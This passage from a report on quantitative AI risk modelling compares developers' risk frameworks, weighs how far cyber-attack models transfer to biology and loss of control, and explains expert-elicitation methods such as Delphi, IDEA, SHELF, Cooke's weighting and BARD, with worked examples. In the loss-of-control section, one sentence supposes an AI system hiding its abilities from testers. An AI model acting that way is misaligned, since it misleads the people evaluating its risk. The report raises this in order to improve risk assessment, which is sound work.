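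Consulting outside experts while a model is being built offers less protection than having the finished model validated. Advisers mostly answer the questions that the modellers think to ask, and the modellers can ignore the answers or change the model afterwards. A validator also examines the parts of the model that nobody asked about.

SaferAI also has its own assumptions. Its criteria come from a risk management framework written mostly by its own staff, and they reward companies for the kind of quantitative modelling that SaferAI promotes. Third-party validation of risk models makes up only 2 per cent of the overall score, slightly less than the share for having a board committee that oversees risk. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that shares the top score for validation.

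Other assessors reach different results. The AI Lab Watch scorecard gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 per cent respectively. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that they score only written commitments, while others also count safety research and technical documentation. A company with good but undocumented practices would therefore score badly in their assessment. They publish the reasoning behind every score so that readers can dispute it.

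### From cyberattacks to biology and loss of control

Murray and colleagues believe their method will also work for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control over AI systems. They argue these all involve an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. They make no such claim for diffuse problems such as labour-market disruption. So far they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

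The basic equation should also work well for biological weapons, and others have already tried parts of this approach. xAI's framework lists five steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. Luca Righetti (2025) considered a hypothetical AI system that enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and estimated how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would become. These examples show that modellers can apply the method to biology, but not that its answers are accurate.

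The contents of the cyber models will transfer much less well. RAND's five tiers describe hackers, and according to the workshop report, biology, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK. Modellers in those fields have to draw up the steps themselves, so more of a model's structure will depend on who builds it. They will also have fewer people to ask. Murray and colleagues expect fewer experts to know both biology and AI than both cybersecurity and AI.

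The historical record is also thinner. A lack of recent biological attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the baseline frequency. Twenty years without an attack would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with any constant rate below about one attack every seven years. It would also give no information about which steps had stopped potential attackers.

Some of the assumptions do not hold for loss of control. Murray and colleagues note that there is no baseline without AI, because without AI there is nothing to lose control of. Actors and attempts are also difficult to count. A thousand copies of one AI system share the same flaws, so their attempts are not independent in the way that those of a thousand criminal groups might be. The actor is also the system being tested, and if it hid its abilities, testers would underestimate its risk in the cases where the estimate mattered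 most.

The other two proposals should be easier to carry over, at least as general methods. An aspect-based search doesn't have to start with an attacker, and researchers have used Bayesian networks with scarce data to study ecological damage, ship collisions and chains of accidents at industrial plants. But Jackson and colleagues think cyber risk suits their approach particularly well because it has more data than other AI risks, which is a reason to expect weaker results elsewhere.

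### The case for a single author

There are good reasons to let one organisation build a risk model. When several experts estimate small parts of an attack, each may picture a different version of it, and Murray and colleagues warn that the combined result may not describe any coherent attack. SaferAI keeps the same group of experts for a whole model because estimating one parameter helps them estimate the others. A single author can also work faster, which matters when each new AI system may invalidate old estimates. Workshop participants noted that broad participation makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure.

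Access to confidential information is probably the strongest reason for AI developers to build risk models themselves. They can see how people use their systems. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, for example, documented a criminal who extorted 17 organisations, a case that an outside group would have struggled to find. Some workshop participants therefore argued that developers should build at least the baseline risk models, and that external evaluators should then challenge or extend them using independent information.

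These are reasons for one organisation to write the model, but it doesn't have to be the only judge of the result. A coherent model can still leave out an important cause, and speed is less useful if the model is wrong. Confidentiality limits what a company can show to outsiders, especially when the details might help an attacker. But workshop participants suggested that a model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, which may be more sensitive. A company could therefore let reviewers examine its scenarios, causal links and baseline while keeping the most sensitive numbers to itself.

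## How does a structured panel turn expert opinion into numbers?

Once modellers have settled the structure of a risk model, they need values for its parameters. If they ask a few respected specialists around a table, the most senior or most confident person often sways the rest, and afterwards nobody can trace where a number came from. Structured procedures try to prevent this. Burgman and colleagues list the features most of these procedures share. A facilitator runs the process, and each expert makes a private estimate before hearing anyone else's. The experts then see the other estimates and may get to revise their own.

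The best-known procedures are Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield method and Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how much the experts talk to each other and in how their answers are combined into one.

### Choosing experts and wording questions

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, advises organisers to invite anyone who can understand the questions to join a panel, because age, publications and professional standing are poor predictors of who will estimate well. Past performance on similar questions is a better predictor, but organisers rarely have that information. The guide recommends 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds. Groups gain little accuracy beyond about 6 to 12 members, but a few extra people allow for dropouts.

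In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues report a 2016 test of this advice. They asked 76 people to forecast conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of coral-eating starfish, which monitoring programmes later measured. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants were people whom no colleague had recommended. Participants nominated 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the typical man's 80 per cent intervals contained the truth only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for the typical woman, though the women's intervals were also somewhat wider. Most participants worked in ecology or a related field, so the test shows only that the usual signs of seniority don't help much in predicting accuracy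 among people who already know the subject, not that knowledge is irrelevant.

Wording matters at least as much. "How likely is a phishing attack to succeed?" doesn't specify who is attacking, whom they attack or what counts as success. A better question might be "Of 100 phishing campaigns that criminal groups run against American companies with fewer than 250 employees in 2027, how many will obtain at least one working password?" Asking for a count out of 100 also leaves less room for misreading than asking for a probability. The IDEA guide recommends that at least two specialists from outside the panel check the draft, but some mistakes still get through. Two of the fourteen reef questions were ambiguous, and in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had to discard answers from two experts who had misread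 the question.

Background data can also distort the answers, because people anchor on the first number they see. Hemming and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the data until everyone has made a first estimate. This is awkward for questions about AI uplift, because an expert needs a baseline to judge an increase.

The last constraint is fatigue. The guide allows 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. A model with twelve attack steps and five levels of AI capability could need 60 estimates for the success probabilities alone, which would take each expert at least three full days.

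### Delphi

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. It normally works as follows.

1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions. The experts answer separately, and their names stay hidden from each other.
2. The coordinator sends back a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, often with the reasons that people gave.
3. The experts answer again. Anyone who stays far from the rest explains why.
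4. The coordinator repeats this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop moving, and then usually reports the median.

Answering separately keeps experts from anchoring on whoever speaks first. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds without embarrassment. The feedback is meant to catch misreadings and share evidence that only one person had.

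But the feedback also creates pressure to conform. Suppose four experts answer 10 per cent and a fifth, who has read a report the others haven't, answers 40. If she moves to 15 because she dislikes being the outlier, the panel agrees more closely but its estimate gets worse. A summary that contains only numbers makes this more likely, because the other four never learn about the report.

### IDEA

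IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) keeps Delphi's private estimates and adds a proper discussion between them. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions, and SaferAI uses it for AI risk.

In the Investigate stage, experts research the questions on their own. They may consult anyone except the other members of the panel. For each quantity they answer four questions, in this order:

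1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the extremes first because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to anchor on it and set the limits too close to it. Naming a low and a high value also prompts the expert to think of reasons the answer might be surprising. The word "plausible" discourages useless limits such as 0 and 100 per cent. People are also less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when an organiser demands, say, a 90 per cent interval.

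As a result, the intervals arrive at different confidence levels, and the analyst has to rescale them before anyone can compare them. If B is the best guess, L and U the limits, C the expert's confidence and S the standard level, then

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

Take an expert who thinks that 0.20 of phishing campaigns succeed and is 60 per cent confident that the true share lies between 0.10 and 0.40. At the 80 per cent level, the limits become

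0.20 − 0.10 × 80/60 ≈ 0.07

0.20 + 0.20 × 80/60 ≈ 0.47.

This rule is easy to explain but crude. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of the best guess, going from 60 to 80 per cent would widen the interval by a factor of 1.52 instead of 1.33 and give roughly 0.05 to 0.50. The rule can also produce negative limits when probabilities are small. If an expert gives a best guess of 0.05 and a 50 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.15, the lower limit at the 90 per cent level falls below zero, so the analyst sets it to zero, a value the expert had deliberately avoided. Hemming and colleagues defend the rule by saying that it is mainly meant to let experts compare their answers, and that anyone who dislikes the rescaled interval can change it in the second round.

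The four-part question suits quantities and proportions. When experts estimate the probability of a single event, such as a successful attack on a particular power grid next year, they skip the part about confidence, because few people can say how confident they are in their own degree of belief.

In the Discuss stage, the experts see everyone's estimates under code names, and a facilitator asks what could make the answer unusually high or low. This discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. The facilitator does not seek consensus, which reduces the pressure to conform. Each expert then makes a final private Estimate, and the analyst Aggregates the results, usually by averaging the lower limits, best guesses and upper limits separately.

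One group in the reef test shows why discussion helps. Its members estimated how many starfish a survey would find per two-minute tow. All but one estimated 0.5 or lower, but the remaining estimate was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the 0.14 that the survey found.

The gains were smaller across all thirteen questions with usable answers. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues had randomly assigned the participants to eight groups, and 58 people stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best guess, 36 became more accurate overall. The typical group's 80 per cent intervals contained the true answer to nine questions (69 per cent) before discussion and ten (77 per cent) after it.

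Averaging the experts' estimates reduced error more than discussing them did. On the error score that Hemming and colleagues used, where lower is better, the typical individual scored 0.042 in the first round and the typical group scored 0.032 before any discussion. After discussion, the typical group scored 0.027. When a group's best estimate changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time. Every participant saw feedback and took part in discussion, so the test cannot separate the effect of either one from the effect of making a second estimate.

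IDEA's developers also tried it on geopolitical questions, in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. According to the guide by Hemming and colleagues, Hanea and others found that adding a single discussion to a standard Delphi process made answers more accurate, and that past performance on similar questions identified the most valuable experts. Hanea helped develop IDEA and co-authored the guide and the reef test, so most of this evidence comes from one group of researchers.

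### The Sheffield method

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, ends in an agreement. Two statisticians, Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, developed it.

1. The facilitator trains the experts in probability and gives all of them the same dossier of evidence.
2. Each expert privately writes down a plausible range, then a median, then quartiles. The quartiles and the median divide the range into four parts that the expert considers equally likely.
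3. The facilitator fits a probability curve to each expert's answers and displays the curves together. The experts discuss why they differ.
4. The group agrees on one curve. It should represent what a rational impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion, which need not be what any of the experts believes.
5. The facilitator spells out what the curve implies, for instance a one in twenty chance that the value exceeds 0.6, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

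The dossier counters the tendency to judge by the cases that come to mind most easily. Setting the range before the median guards against anchoring and overconfidence, as in IDEA. The imaginary observer lets experts agree without giving up their own views, and makes it harder to treat the session as a negotiation.

SHELF and IDEA differ on when experts should see the evidence. In SHELF, everyone reads it before estimating, so that differences in the answers reflect judgement rather than ignorance of a report. The IDEA guide suggests holding it back until after the first estimates, so that those are independent. Which is better probably depends on whether the available data are relevant to the question. Past figures on AI-assisted attacks may be badly out of date, so there is a good case for holding them back.

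SHELF has the practical advantage of producing a whole probability distribution, which a Monte Carlo simulation needs. IDEA produces three numbers, and its guide doesn't specify whether a "best guess" is a mean, a median or the single most likely value. Murray and colleagues treat it as the most likely value. If an expert meant the median, and the distribution has a long upper tail, the fitted curve will tend to overestimate the quantity.

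The disadvantage is that the experts reach their final agreement in open discussion, where a forceful expert can regain the influence that the private estimates took away. The agreed curve also doesn't show how far apart the experts were. The result depends a lot on the facilitator's skill.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method, which he and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The experts do not have to agree or even meet.

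Each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of test questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the test questions, but the analyst does or soon will. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one test question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews 33 studies whose panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions.

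For each question, the expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. These values mark out four ranges, which should contain the true answer 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time over many questions. With 20 questions, the ideal split is therefore 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The calibration score measures how surprising the actual result would be if the expert's ranges were right. Suppose that the answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4. The analyst first computes the mismatch between the observed and expected shares, adding up observed × ln(observed/expected) over the four ranges:

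2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.45) ≈ 0.311

Multiplying by twice the number of questions gives 12.4. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 12.4, which is about 0.006. Chance alone would produce a match this bad or worse about six times in a thousand.

| Where 20 true answers fall | What it suggests | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
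| 1, 9, 9, 1 | Ranges exactly right | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | Slightly overconfident | 0.62 |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | Underconfident | 0.24 |
| 1, 4, 14, 1 | Medians too low | 0.12 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | Very overconfident | 0.006 |

This calibration score uses a different scale from the reef test, where calibration meant the share of intervals that contained the truth. The score also depends on the number of questions. An overconfident expert with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2 on ten questions has the same shares as the expert in the last row but scores 0.10.

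An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. This score compares the expert's distribution with a flat one spread over a background range, which is slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers. Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as the three values scores 0.55, while one who gives 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

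An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The software chooses the cutoff that gives the combined panel the highest score on the test questions.

In an invented panel of three experts, Ana has a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.55. Ben, who gives wider ranges, has scores of 0.24 and 0.23. Carl, who is overconfident, has 0.006 and 1.15. Before any cutoff, Ana gets about 85 per cent of the weight, Ben 14 per cent and Carl 2 per cent. Carl's high information score barely helps him because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. Across the 33 studies, the best-calibrated member of a panel typically had a calibration score about 890,000 times as high as the worst.

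Each part of the procedure has a purpose. The test replaces reputation with performance, and calibration penalises overconfidence. The information score discourages evasive answers.

### Averaging the answers

Except in SHELF, someone has to choose a formula for combining the estimates, and that choice can matter more than the discussion. Suppose three experts estimate the chance that an attack succeeds at 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The table shows the combined estimate under three common rules, and how it changes if one expert's estimate becomes more extreme.

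| Rule | 1%, 10%, 50% | 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 1%, 10%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20% | 20% | 34% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 5% | 18% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability to odds (1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1), multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. A tenfold fall in the lowest estimate barely changes the mean but roughly halves the geometric mean of odds. The median stays the same, which limits the effect of typing errors but also of a lone expert who is right.

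In the invented ransomware case from earlier, with 200 attempts a year and $1 million per success, the mean implies about $41 million in expected damage and the geometric mean of odds about $19 million. The mean suits a modeller who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because expected damage is then the average of the three experts' predictions. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are making noisy guesses at the same number and tend to be wrong by a factor, not by a fixed amount. A modeller should choose between them before seeing which gives the more convenient answer.

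Experts' whole distributions can be combined by averaging their limits, as IDEA usually does, or by averaging the probabilities they assign to each possible value. Suppose one expert is 90 per cent sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities spreads the result over both experts' ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) use this example in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* and call averaging the limits "a very common and rather severe mistake".

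Colson and Cooke report that averaging experts' limits failed a standard calibration test at the 5 per cent level in 18 of the 33 studies. In the ground beef example, the mean of the 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to the true answer of 200. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge such findings but still average limits for now, because participants understand the method, it requires no assumptions about the shape of each distribution, and an earlier study found that it performed as well as more complex methods.

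### Do Cooke's weights work?

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate on the test questions. This uneven accuracy leaves room for performance weights to improve on equal weights, and they did so on the test questions in 32 of the 33 studies. But this comparison is circular, because the analysts had chosen the weights to do well on those same questions.

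Cross-validation avoids the circularity. The analyst sets the weights using about 80 per cent of the test questions and scores the panel on the rest. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and the analyst averages the scores over all 45. On this measure, Colson and Cooke found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur about one time in a thousand. The later paper by Cooke and colleagues covers 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 test questions, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

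The score multiplies calibration by information, and the performance-weighted panels came out ahead because their ranges were much narrower. They were slightly worse calibrated on the held-out questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. For a company deciding whether an AI system is safe to release, a range that is too narrow may be worse than one that is too wide, in which case equal weights would be the more cautious choice.

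Earlier researchers were less convinced. Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights would work on new questions. He removed one test question at a time and predicted it from the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

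Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After five heads and five tails, both have done equally well, so the weighted forecast is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the expert who favours heads has done better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the other's weight. This lowers the forecast for the missing tail to 32 per cent. The same happens whichever toss the analyst removes, and over all ten the method looks about a hundred times worse than it is.

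The argument is sound, and a milder version of the bias should also affect the 80 per cent splits, so the bias can't explain why performance weights do better there. Some doubts remain. With ten test questions, each of these splits leaves only two for scoring the panel. In every split, the panel is also scored only on other test questions, never on the questions the study was about. Cooke co-wrote both of the large comparisons, although their computer code came from a separate team led by Eggstaff, which had found the same advantage in 62 mostly older studies.

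Another objection is that a high scorer may just have been lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. If skill did not persist from one question to the next, shuffling would make no difference. The real panels did differ from the shuffled ones, and the odds of chance producing a difference that large were about one in a million or less.

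For anyone who wants only a single best number, most of the benefit comes from combining the experts' full distributions instead of averaging their medians. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the medians, the typical error was 1.46 times as large as when they averaged the full distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. It was 1.65 times as large as the error with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore reduced the error by only about another 11 per cent, and even that may overstate the benefit if the weights came from the same questions used to measure the error. Asking experts for ranges and combining them properly is worthwhile even for a panel that has no test questions.

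None of these studies ran all four procedures on the same questions, so they don't show which is best overall. An organiser could also combine procedures, for example by running IDEA's two rounds and then applying Cooke's weights to the final estimates.

### Writing test questions about AI risk

A good test question comes from the experts' own field and has an answer that they don't know but the analyst will. It should also require the same kind of reasoning as the questions of interest. For example, food safety specialists use much the same reasoning to estimate contamination in ground beef as they do to estimate how many people it makes ill.

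AI risk has few questions of this kind because data on harm from AI are scarce. An analyst could ask about ordinary breaches (for example, the median ransom payment in a report due next month) or about the next AI system's score on a hacking benchmark. But estimating uplift requires knowledge of attackers, AI systems and how the two interact. An expert on criminal groups might do well on the ransom question without knowing how much a language model would help those groups.

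The questions of interest are also hypothetical, since they concern how often attackers would succeed with an AI system of a given ability. Real attackers use many systems of different strengths, and defenders adapt in the meantime, so nobody observes that success rate directly. Waiting for real outcomes doesn't help much either, because if an answer takes a year to arrive, the AI system will have been replaced before the experts' weights are ready.

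Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. Suppose an expert gives each of 20 independent events a 1 per cent chance, and the true chance is 3 per cent. There is a 54 per cent chance that none of them will happen, and the expert's forecasts will then look sensible even though they understated the risk. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take hundreds of questions.

The best source of calibration questions is probably controlled studies like those whose results SaferAI hopes to predict, because they measure uplift directly. Such studies are expensive, and their volunteers are not criminals. An analyst could take ten questions from one study, but an expert who underestimated how much the AI system helped would probably get all ten wrong for that same reason, and Cooke's calibration score would count ten separate failures.

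## How can experts test the structure of a model and not only its numbers?

A panel that follows IDEA or Cooke's method answers the questions it receives. An expert who thinks the model lacks a cause, or that an arrow points the wrong way, can say so in the discussion, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to act on it. Burgman and colleagues conclude that fifty years of research on expert judgement have changed how analysts estimate parameters and forecast single events, but have barely changed how they choose a model's structure.

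Some researchers have tried to adapt the procedures for numbers to the structure of a model. But structures are harder to combine than numbers, because two different diagrams have no obvious average.

### Causal maps

The simplest change is for the analyst to build the model with subject experts and stakeholders, an approach Franco and Montibeller call facilitated modelling.

1. The group lists the factors that matter.
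2. The analyst turns the list into a draft model, writes down its assumptions and shows the group what it predicts.
3. The group criticises the draft. The facilitator asks what would have happened without a particular cause, and what else could explain the same outcome.
4. The analyst revises the model and repeats the process. If disagreements remain, the analyst can look for a version that everyone accepts or keep the rival views as alternative assumptions.

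Groups often begin with a causal map, a diagram with a box for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. People can draw one without knowing any probability theory. They can do it freehand, or an analyst can interview them and turn the nouns in their answers into boxes and the verbs into arrows.

A more thorough approach is to ask about every possible arrow. Nicholson, Mascaro and colleagues (2016), in *Delphi Elicitation for Strategic Risk Assessment*, did this for a Bayesian network about latent tuberculosis in Australia. For each pair of variables, the experts considered whether the first influences the second, and then the reverse. Five variables require 20 questions and twelve require 132. At the IDEA guide's pace of 15 to 20 questions a day, the larger model would take at least a week, although questions about arrows should be quicker to answer than questions about probabilities.

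To reduce the number of questions, the modellers sort the variables into tiers by time. A disease can cause a symptom but a symptom rarely causes a disease, so they ask only about the first direction. With two variables in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third, the number of questions falls from 20 to 12. However, experts can no longer object to the order of the tiers. If a cyber modeller put security spending in the first tier and successful attacks in the last, the experts wouldn't be asked whether attacks lead companies to spend more. The modellers also choose the variables before the experts see any questions, so the experts test only the arrows between them.

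Burgman and colleagues report that people find it burdensome to be asked about every pair, and that the resulting maps tend to have many more links than freehand ones. People drawing freehand may forget real links, or people who are asked about a link may tend to say yes even when it is too weak to matter. The difference in the number of links alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Organisers also have to decide whether people should draw together or separately. A group that draws together ends up with one map, but its most confident member may have shaped it. Separate maps keep the views independent, but people use different words for the same thing and include different variables. Scavarda and colleagues found that maps their participants drew independently had too many unconnected boxes to be useful, so an analyst used a mathematical method to group similar boxes. Whoever groups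 the boxes has to decide when two of them mean the same thing, which is another judgement about the model's structure.

### Thirteen models of forest fires

Burgman and colleagues' main example is a workshop that Cawson and others held on fire in Australia's wet eucalypt forests. Most research on fire behaviour concerns drier places, so experts could easily disagree. The organisers brought together 21 of them and deliberately mixed people with different experience. Each group listed factors that affect whether a fire starts and how intensely it burns. The groups then ranked the factors, discussed their differences and drew models.

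The workshop produced 13 models. One group built its model around moisture and another around microclimate, the local conditions beneath the trees. These ideas overlap, because shade and shelter help keep a forest damp, but they would lead a researcher to measure different things. If the organisers had asked only one group, they would have received a reasonable model without learning about the other.

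The experts widely agreed that drought, weather, topography and the moisture in dead leaves and twigs were important. Their models differed more on less well understood factors, such as heatwaves, the traits of living plants and the moisture in larger pieces of wood, and on how the factors were linked. The organisers used these differences to choose research priorities. They traced some of the differences to the experts' backgrounds, which had influenced what data each person had collected. They concluded that comparing the models was more useful than agreeing on one.

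They also produced a consensus diagram by counting how often each theme and arrow appeared across the 13 models. It connects every theme to every other, except that no arrow joins climate directly to fire, arguably because climate acts through the weather.

Adding every expert's arrows to the map may satisfy the experts, but Burgman and colleagues see a problem with having so many, because they make the map harder to test. Leaving out an arrow has consequences that researchers can check. For example, if a map has no direct arrow from climate to fire, it implies that climate affects fire only through other variables, such as the weather. If weather is the only such variable, two otherwise similar forests with the same weather should have the same chance of fire, even if their climates differ. Researchers can check this against fire records. A map with an arrow between every pair of variables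 has no such implications, so no data could contradict its structure.

### Why experts can't simply vote on arrows

The tuberculosis modellers describe a rule from Serwylo for combining their experts' answers, which counts each yes as +1 and each no as −1. Keeping every arrow with a positive total will often work, but it can also produce a map that no expert believes and that a Bayesian network cannot represent.

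Suppose three experts are discussing attempted attacks (A), successful breaches (B) and spending on defence (C). The first draws A → B → C, the second B → C → A, and the third C → A → B.

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | Yes | No | Yes | +1 |
| B → C | Yes | Yes | No | +1 |
| C → A | No | Yes | Yes | +1 |

None of the three experts' maps has a loop, and each arrow in the combined map appears in two of them. But the combined map runs from A to B to C and back to A, which isn't allowed in a Bayesian network. All three arrows have equal support, so an analyst can't break the loop by removing the weakest one. Removing any arrow also leaves exactly one expert's original map, so the analyst would be choosing between the experts. Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that elections can have the same problem, because one majority can prefer X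 to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X.

In this example, all three experts may be right. More attempts lead to more breaches, companies respond by spending more on defence, and better defences discourage attackers. Each expert has described part of this cycle and left out a different link. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent the whole cycle because it has a separate copy of each variable for each period. This year's attempts affect this year's breaches, which affect next year's spending and then next year's attempts. The arrows never run backward in time, so there is no loop. Nicholson and colleagues recommend these networks for modelling feedback, but acknowledge that they are more complicated. The totals in the table don't show that such a network is needed, so someone has to ask the experts what they meant.

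Voting can also remove a connection that every expert believes in. Suppose three experts all expect an AI system to help criminals break into company networks. One thinks it will improve phishing messages, another that it will find software flaws, and the third that it will guess passwords, and each rejects the other two routes. Each route gets one yes and two noes, a total of −1, so the combined map shows no connection between the AI system and break-ins, even though all three experts believe there is one.

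The wording of a question can also lead experts to add unnecessary arrows. In a Bayesian network, an arrow stands for direct influence. A chain of five variables has four direct links, but every variable also influences all the later ones indirectly, so an expert who is asked "Does X influence Y?" about each pair could correctly say yes ten times. If each variable has two states, the network needs 9 probabilities with four arrows and 31 with ten. A better question would be "If everything else in the diagram stayed the same, would changing X still affect Y?"

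### Comparing complete models

Burgman and colleagues describe a procedure that Shea and colleagues proposed for teams that build working mathematical models, for example of a disease outbreak.

1. Several teams separately model the same problem and predict what each possible intervention would do.
2. A facilitator leads a discussion in the style of Delphi. The teams compare results, look for the reasons behind their differences and share information.
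3. Each team revises its own model and predictions independently.
4. Decision-makers receive the combined projections, including how much they vary, and choose what to do.
5. Carrying out the decision raises more detailed questions, and the teams can take these through the same process.

In the ammonia plant exercise, the organisers told the teams which assumptions to use in common before they recalculated. Shea's teams hear why the others made different assumptions but decide for themselves what to change. This makes any later agreement more informative, though a team may still change its assumptions just because its result is unusual.

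Asking about interventions also keeps the comparison focused on the decision. Two teams might disagree about how ransomware groups choose their victims, yet both find that faster software updates prevent more damage than any other measure on the list. A company could then act without settling the disagreement. If the teams recommend different measures, the company knows which part of the structure to investigate first.

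Burgman and colleagues find a partial parallel in finance. Analysts who publish company valuations build their models separately, but they can see each other's forecasts and adjust their own relative to the consensus. Analysts who work for investors can study those models and question the people who built them. Financial incentives make this happen without a facilitator. But Burgman and colleagues note that the analysts lack diversity and rarely seek broad input, so their models could easily share mistakes.

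None of these methods is proven. Burgman and colleagues found few well-documented cases, and they advise against adopting their suggested process without substantial further research. They describe how Shea's procedure should work but don't report how well it performed.

### Building a network with BARD

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) is software that guides a group through building an entire Bayesian network in six steps. It is designed for people with no previous experience of these networks (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020). IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, funded its early development through a programme to improve analysts' reasoning.

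1. Each person reads the problem and lists the main hypotheses and evidence.
2. They choose the variables and the states each one can take, such as "true" and "false".
3. They draw the arrows.
4. They fill in the probability tables.
5. They enter evidence into the network and see how its conclusions change.
6. They write a report.

At every step, people must make their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. They work under pseudonyms, and the software prompts them to give reasons for their choices. They can return to an earlier step, for instance to add a variable after the network produces a strange result. A facilitator assembles the group's version by combining several people's work or adopting one person's, or the group can use the version its members rate highest.

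This is looser than a traditional Delphi process. Running several rounds at each of six steps would take too long, so people move at their own pace and see each other's work directly. Nicholson and colleagues accept that some of the biases Delphi is meant to prevent may therefore return. The facilitator has the final say over what goes into the group's model. This gives one person a lot of influence over the structure, though the others can see the result and object.

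One of BARD's training problems shows how much a single variable can matter. A swimmer has tested positive for a banned drug, first on one sample and then on a second. One per cent of swimmers cheat, the test catches 95 per cent of cheats, and it wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The probability that she cheated is

(0.01 × 0.95²) / (0.01 × 0.95² + 0.99 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.96.

Her doctor then confirms that she was taking a medicine that can trigger a positive result. Among people who take it, the test flags 98 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of the innocent. The probability becomes

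(0.01 × 0.98²) / (0.01 × 0.98² + 0.99 × 0.10²) ≈ 0.49.

A network without a variable for the medicine would stay at 96 per cent whatever the doctor said. Its error rates could be accurate for swimmers in general, since few take the medicine. Checking those rates more carefully would not reveal the missing variable, but experts might find it by asking what else could make both samples test positive.

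### How well BARD works

The BARD team ran three experiments and measured the results with Glass's delta, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the control group's standard deviation. In the first, 29 people used BARD alone and 30 used ordinary office software to solve probability problems. BARD's users did better, with a delta of 0.8.

*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) reports the largest experiment, which tested the whole BARD system. Researchers randomly assigned 198 people to 25 BARD teams and had 58 others work alone with Google's office software. Over five weeks, the participants worked on three problems. One was about a cyberattack and included sources of evidence with related errors, which people find difficult to handle. The BARD teams did better on all three problems, with effect sizes of 1.6, 2.2 and 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 1.4 puts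 the average team ahead of about 92 per cent of the people who worked alone.

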